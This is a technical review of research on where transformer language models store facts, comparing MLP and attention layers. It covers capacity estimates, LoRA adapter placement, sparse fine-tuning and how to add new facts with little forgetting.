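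An MLP layer can store its facts correctly and still be hard for attention to use. Attention rarely passes on exactly the right vector, because it mixes in a little of the surrounding tokens. If a fact's margin is small, this noise is enough to produce a wrong answer. When Dugan and colleagues adjusted how the vectors were spaced, the layers that held more facts were harder for attention to use. Attention-only tuning could cause the same problem.

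Replacing the whole MLP layer can edit the facts a model stores. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, then changed 10% of the authors. Installing a new MLP layer gave an editing score of 0.999 out of 1, compared with 0.550 for the best method that adjusted the existing layer. The comparison gives replacement an advantage, because the new layer was trained on the complete corrected list. The result also depends on a model designed to keep its facts in one removable layer, unlike ordinary language models.

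### Facts in the embedding table

One study appears to contradict the idea that capacity grows in proportion to the number of weights. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) trained one-layer transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times. They looked for the smallest width at which a model could learn every fact. As the number of facts $F$ rose from 45 to 49,920, this width grew only as $\log F$. The number of attention and MLP weights grows with the square of the width, so the number of these weights needed grew only as $(\log F)^2$.

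Basareh and colleagues blame the difference from earlier results on short training and limited tuning, but the embedding table is probably at least as important. They trained it along with everything else, and it gained new rows as the number of facts increased. By the counting argument above, $(\log F)^2$ weights of fixed precision can't hold $F$ random facts once $F$ is large, so the embeddings must hold an increasing share.

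In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, the vocabulary stayed the same no matter how many people they added, and Nichani and colleagues kept the token vectors fixed. Those two studies are therefore better evidence of how many facts attention and MLP layers can hold. Basareh and colleagues' result shows that a model can also store facts outside those layers.

### An equal-density baseline for Qwen2.5-0.5B

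Suppose every weight in Qwen2.5-0.5B could hold 2 bits. Using Shapiro's counts for its 24 blocks, and assigning the rest of the model to the embedding table, the capacities would be:

| Part of the model | Weights | Capacity at 2 bits per weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 44 million | 88 million bits | 9% |
| MLP layers | 314 million | 627 million bits | 64% |
| Embedding table | 136 million | 272 million bits | 28% |

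The attention layers could hold the attributes, excluding names, of about 1.8 million of Allen-Zhu and Li's imaginary people, and the MLP layers could hold those of about 13 million. The MLP layers would hold 88% of the facts stored in the blocks, even though no part of the model specialises in facts.

Finding that MLP layers matter several times more than attention is not enough to show specialisation, because their larger size would lead one to expect it. In GPT-2 XL, MLP layers have twice as many weights as attention, and severing them did about twice as much damage to recall. Severing measures how much recall depends on a component, not how much that component stores, so the close match between these ratios may be a coincidence. But the result could occur even if MLP layers store no more per weight than attention.

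The baseline also gives a simple reason why attention-only tuning might preserve facts. Attention-only tuning leaves 88% of the weights in each block unchanged, so it would leave about 88% of the facts stored there unchanged. Freezing any other 88% of the weights would protect as many stored facts, though the model might not recall them equally well.

Attention's share of the facts in Qwen's blocks could be lower than 12%, because that figure assumes attention and MLP weights store equally many facts per parameter. If only $W_V$ and $W_O$ can store facts, as in Nichani and colleagues' constructions, half of Qwen's attention weights store none and the share falls to about 7%. MLP layers may also hold a larger share of the facts that appear rarely in training, since models without MLP layers did worse when each fact appeared 100 times.

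### Do these figures apply to models trained on ordinary text?

An ordinary model probably stores less than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter, because it also has to learn grammar, style and reasoning, and much of its training data isn't worth remembering. When Allen-Zhu and Li made seven-eighths of the training text biographies of people who almost never reappeared, the model's capacity for the remaining facts, which each appeared 100 times, fell by a factor of 20. Putting a special token in front of the useful text, as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

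A model can also store a fact without being able to use it. When the biographies came in varied wordings, models fine-tuned on questions about half of the imaginary people could answer questions about most of the others. When each person had only one biography, models stored almost as many bits but could answer almost none of the questions.

The invented facts are random and independent, so a model has to memorise each one. Real facts often follow patterns. For example, someone born in Osaka probably speaks Japanese, and a model that has learned this pattern needs less capacity to store that person's language. Attention and MLP layers may differ in how well they learn such patterns, which these capacity measurements don't test.

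Capacity is also a poor guide to where a model stores its facts when it could hold more. Allen-Zhu and Li's larger models learned small sets of biographies almost perfectly while using only part of their capacity. In such a model, either the attention layers or the MLP layers alone might be able to hold all the facts, and the division between them would depend on which weights learn faster.

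## Which weights learn new facts best?

If a transformer stores facts in its MLP layers, training those layers should teach it new facts better than training attention. In most experiments, it did. But training the MLP layers also worked better on tasks that involve few new facts, so the result is only weak evidence that these layers specialise in storing facts.

### Storing documents in adapters

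LoRA trains a set of corrections called an adapter, which developers can save as a separate file and load when needed. Some developers place adapters according to the claim that MLPs store facts. *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025) uses attention adapters to teach tasks and MLP adapters to teach knowledge, citing Geva's group. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) also teaches facts through the MLP matrices alone. But *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) teaches them through the attention matrices $W_Q$ and $W_V$.

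Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, compared the locations directly, using Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained a separate adapter for each of 20 stories and 20 patient records. The model wrote short questions and answers about each 64-word passage, and they trained the adapter on these without showing it the passage. They then tested the models on 996 questions, very few of which had appeared in training, while removing more and more of the document from the KV cache. Once the whole document was removed, the model could answer only from its weights.

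They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one in the same order. If the longest shared sequence has $L$ words, the model's answer has $m$ and the correct answer has $n$, the usual formula is

$$P = \frac{L}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{L}{n}, \qquad \text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose the correct answer is "in the old mill" and the model writes "at the old stone mill". They share the words "the", "old" and "mill", so $P = 3/5$, $R = 3/4$ and the score is 0.67. The measure gives credit for partly correct answers, but "born in 1978" also scores 0.67 when the right answer is "born in 1987".

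Attention-only adapters did worst, scoring 0.02 to 0.09 below MLP-only adapters. That gap is sizeable relative to the MLP-only scores, which were just 0.207 on the stories and 0.231 on the patient records with the document removed. Training attention as well as the MLP layers added almost nothing, with scores of 0.208 and 0.221.

Zuo and colleagues don't report the number of trained weights in each version, and they don't appear to have matched them. If every version used their default rank of 16, the shapes of the matrices give these totals:

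| Model | Attention adapter | MLP adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11.8 million weights | 21.2 million |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 million weights | 28.3 million |

The attention adapters may have done worse partly because they were smaller. At 2 bits per weight, even the smaller adapters' 13.6 million weights could in theory hold 27 million bits, which is ample for an average story of about 16,000 tokens. But adapters reach their limit much sooner in practice. In *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory*, Back, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained adapters on invented phone books and on false statements, using between 1,000 and 20,000 tokens of material. At a fixed rank, recall fell as they added more items, and it fell earlier at lower ranks.

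The form of the training examples mattered at least as much as which weights were trained. With the document removed, adapters trained on questions and answers scored 0.19 to 0.26, while adapters trained on the document's raw text did little better than no adapter. When the training prompt also included the source passage, scores were 0.11 to 0.13. That training taught the model the same style of answer but let it copy from the passage, so the scores of 0.19 to 0.26 probably reflect stored facts and not just a better answer format.

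### Comparisons with equal numbers of trained weights

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) compares adapters of similar size in Llama 3.1 8B. The attention-only adapter had a rank of 256 and about 0.25 billion trainable weights, while the MLP-only adapter had a rank of 128 and about 0.24 billion. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each, and the attention-only adapter still had a clearly higher loss. Adding attention to an MLP adapter brought no further benefit. The ordering was the same in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

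PEFT, an open-source library for methods such as LoRA, includes a smaller test with a similar result. In its *Method comparison*, adapters on $W_Q$ and $W_V$ reached 48.2% test accuracy with 9.2 million trained weights, and MLP adapters reached 51.3% with 9.5 million. With 7.6 million trained weights, MLP adapters still reached 50.3%.

These comparisons make it unlikely that adapter size alone explains the MLP layers' advantage. But Thinking Machines trained on instructions and reasoning problems, not on new facts, and found the same advantage in reinforcement learning on mathematics. If training the MLP layers works better for almost any task, then its advantage for learning facts doesn't show that those layers have a special role in storing them.

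One possible explanation from Thinking Machines doesn't involve facts at all. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $i$, with one entry for each weight. A small training step of size $\eta$ on token $i$ changes the log-probability of another token $j$ by about $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j$. Leaving aside the embeddings, this dot product has two parts:

$$g_i \cdot g_j = g_i^{\mathrm{attn}} \cdot g_j^{\mathrm{attn}} + g_i^{\mathrm{MLP}} \cdot g_j^{\mathrm{MLP}}$$

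In full fine-tuning, the part of the model with more weights usually contributes more to learning, and Llama 3.1 8B has 4.2 times as many weights in its MLP layers as in attention. Attention-only training leaves out the MLP layers' contribution, so it learns less like full fine-tuning. Raising the rank of the attention adapter doesn't restore that contribution. A comparison between two adapters of the same size can therefore still favor the one attached to the larger matrices.

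A study of reasoning also found a larger role for MLP adapters. In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025) trained a rank-1 adapter on every attention and MLP matrix of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked solutions. They then removed one part of the finished adapter at a time. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Before training | Whole adapter | Attention part removed | MLP part removed |
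|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 23.3 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4 | 91.0 | 90.0 | 84.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 49.0 | 58.1 | 51.5 | 50.5 |

Removing the MLP part hurt performance on mathematics far more than removing the attention part did. The two removals differed by only one percentage point on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge. One would expect the opposite pattern if the MLP part mattered mainly for facts. The MLP part also had three times as many weights, and the two parts had trained together, so removing either may have disrupted the other.

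### Why did Sparse Matrix Tuning favor attention?

He, Jiang and colleagues (2024) got the opposite result in *Sparse Matrix in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. Their method, Sparse Matrix Tuning, divides each weight matrix into blocks of 256 × 256 weights. After 100 warm-up steps, it trains only the blocks with the largest average gradients. They applied it to LLaMA-7B, always training about 0.84% of the weights, and averaged accuracy over eight tests of common sense and school science.

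| Location of the trained weights | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value matrices | 78.7% |
| $W_V$ only | 78.5% |
| Three-quarters attention, one-quarter MLP | 77.8% |
| Half attention, half MLP | 77.3% |
| MLP only | 76.7% |
| $W_Q$ only | 74.2% |
| $W_K$ only | 73.9% |

(The published average for $W_Q$ is 75.3%, but the eight scores behind it average 74.2%.)

Attention's advantage came almost entirely from $W_V$. When the method could choose weights from all three attention matrices, 95% of those it trained were in $W_V$. He et al. conclude that $W_V$ contains most of the model's memory. But the experiment doesn't measure how well the model learned new facts. The training data came from the same eight tasks as the tests, so the model may mainly have learned how to answer those kinds of question.

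The model's design may also explain part of the disagreement with Thinking Machines. LLaMA-7B doesn't use grouped-query attention, so each $W_V$ has 16.8 million weights, four times as many as in Llama 3.1 8B. LLaMA-7B's MLP layers have only twice as many weights as its attention layers. If larger matrices are easier to train, attention should do better in LLaMA-7B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

The training methods differed too. Sparse Matrix Tuning can change a selected block in any direction, while LoRA makes a low-rank change to a whole matrix. He and colleagues also used the same settings for every version, which may have suited attention better. Testing both methods on the same model and data, with a separately tuned learning rate for each location, would show which of these differences matters.

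Even if fine-tuning $W_V$ clearly taught the model new facts better than fine-tuning other weights, that wouldn't show that the model's existing facts are stored there, because Hase's distinction between where a fact is stored and where it is easiest to change applies to fine-tuning too.

### Where do new facts go when every weight can change?

A more direct test is to train all the weights and then find out which changes the model needs to recall the new facts. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) did this in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* with four models, including Llama 3, Gemma and GPT-2 XL. They fine-tuned each on 1,000 invented facts, such as which actors appeared together in a made-up film. They then ran the original model but switched to the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens or in chosen layers.

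Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer restored nearly all recall. Using them everywhere else restored almost none. In some cases, one of the two places was enough by itself, so the models had learned more than one route to the same fact.

Nief and colleagues trained a second model on sentences of the same form that didn't contain the tested facts, to separate the roles of attention and the MLP layers at the last token. Facts could still be recalled with attention weights from this second model, but only if the final MLP layers came from the model that had learned the facts. The MLP layers therefore had to learn the particular fact, while attention only had to learn the form of the task.

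This is better evidence for storage in MLP layers than a difference in training scores, because training could change both kinds of layer. But it applies only to recall at the last token. At the actor's name, the new information might be in the attention layers, the MLP layers or both.

### Why frozen MLP layers still take part

In *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA*, Zuo, Huang and Wang (2026) trained rank-8 adapters on only the attention matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ in Qwen2.5-0.5B, using four datasets of instructions, code and dialogue. They then used path patching, which changes one component's output and measures the effect on the model's prediction. MLP layers accounted for 58.4% of the total effect and attention for 41.6%, although training had changed no MLP weights.

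The 58.4% is a poor measure of what the training did, because MLP layers affect predictions in any transformer. Without an adapter, their share was already 56% to 60% on the three datasets for which the researchers report it. A second experiment isolates the adapter's effect better. The researchers recorded each layer's output with the adapter switched off, then inserted one recorded output at a time into the tuned model. By this measure, the MLP share was 62% to 64% on the same datasets. That is 4 to 6 points higher than without an adapter, but the increase is hard to interpret. Inserting a model's own outputs back into it would change nothing, so the baseline must come from a different kind of intervention.

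Frozen MLP layers take part because their input changes. Suppose an MLP layer $M$ normally receives $z$, and attention-only tuning adds $\delta$ to the output of the attention layer before it. Leaving aside normalisation, the residual stream after the block changes by

$$\Delta r = \delta + \big[M(z+\delta) - M(z)\big]$$

The first term comes directly from attention and the second from the frozen MLP layer. For example, a single MLP unit with the fixed rule $M(z) = 3\max(0, z-1)$ outputs zero at $z = 0.9$. If attention adds 0.3, the input becomes 1.2 and the unit outputs 0.6, so the frozen unit contributes twice as much to the change as attention does directly.

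Attention-only tuning can therefore teach a model to use facts that its MLP layers already store. If the model has never learned that a certain actor appeared in a certain film, the trained attention weights have to supply that association, although the frozen MLP layers may help turn it into the right word.

### Writing to a few memory slots

Sparse memory fine-tuning is another way to train weights outside attention with little forgetting. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues, 2025) used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a memory layer replaces one of the 22 MLP layers. The memory has a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, each of the layer's four heads finds the 32 slots whose keys best match the input and adds up their values, weighted by how well they match. Each token therefore uses only a small fraction of the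 slots, whereas an ordinary MLP layer uses all its weights for every token.

The method trains only slots that the new text uses heavily and ordinary text rarely uses. It ranks them with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the distinctive words in a document:

$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\,\log\frac{|B|+1}{|B_i|+1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ while processing the current batch of text. $B$ is a set of 1,000 batches of general web text, and $B_i$ is the subset in which the model reads slot $i$. Suppose two slots each receive 1% of the reads in the current batch. If the model reads the first slot in all 1,000 general batches, that slot scores zero. If it reads the second slot in only nine, that slot scores $0.01 \times \log(1001/10) \approx 0.046$. The method trains the values of the 500 highest-scoring slots and freezes everything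 else, including attention.

Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another. They measured forgetting by the model's F1 score on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. F1 measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The score fell by 89% of its original value with full fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model learned at least as many new facts with the sparse method as with the other two.

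The comparison isn't perfectly even. The baseline model had an ordinary MLP layer in place of the memory, and the memory model began with better scores. The researchers also used a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) for the sparse method. They report that the sparse method still forgot less when all the methods used the same optimizer. Switching the baselines to the sparse method's optimizer made them forget less but also learn less.

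Training every slot that the new text used, instead of only the selected ones, caused more forgetting without teaching noticeably more. Fully fine-tuning the memory model was far worse. The LoRA baseline covered both the attention and MLP layers, so the results don't show whether attention-only LoRA would have caused less forgetting.

Developers can also add memory layers to a finished model. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced three MLP layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with memory layers, then trained these on general conversation to restore the model's abilities. Sparse updates then taught the model trivia with little forgetting. With full fine-tuning, the model learned little and got worse at mathematics, but learning this little suggests poor settings, so the comparison isn't a strong baseline.

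### Choosing where to add facts

The choice of weights that best protects old facts may be worse for adding new ones. Zhu's group saw a similar trade-off. With attention-only tuning, the model forgot less overall but learned much less about medical images. Attention-only tuning makes more sense when a model already has the facts it needs and has to learn a new task. For new facts, MLP adapters are the better starting point, as long as developers also test what the model forgets.

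How much they would forget is unclear, because the comparisons by Zuo and colleagues, Thinking Machines, and He and colleagues measured how well each location learned but did not measure forgetting.

Keeping each document in its own adapter avoids permanent forgetting, because unloading the adapter restores the original model exactly. The system then has to load the right adapter for each question. When Back and colleagues chose adapters by how closely a question resembled each document, the model sometimes did worse than with a single adapter trained on all the documents.
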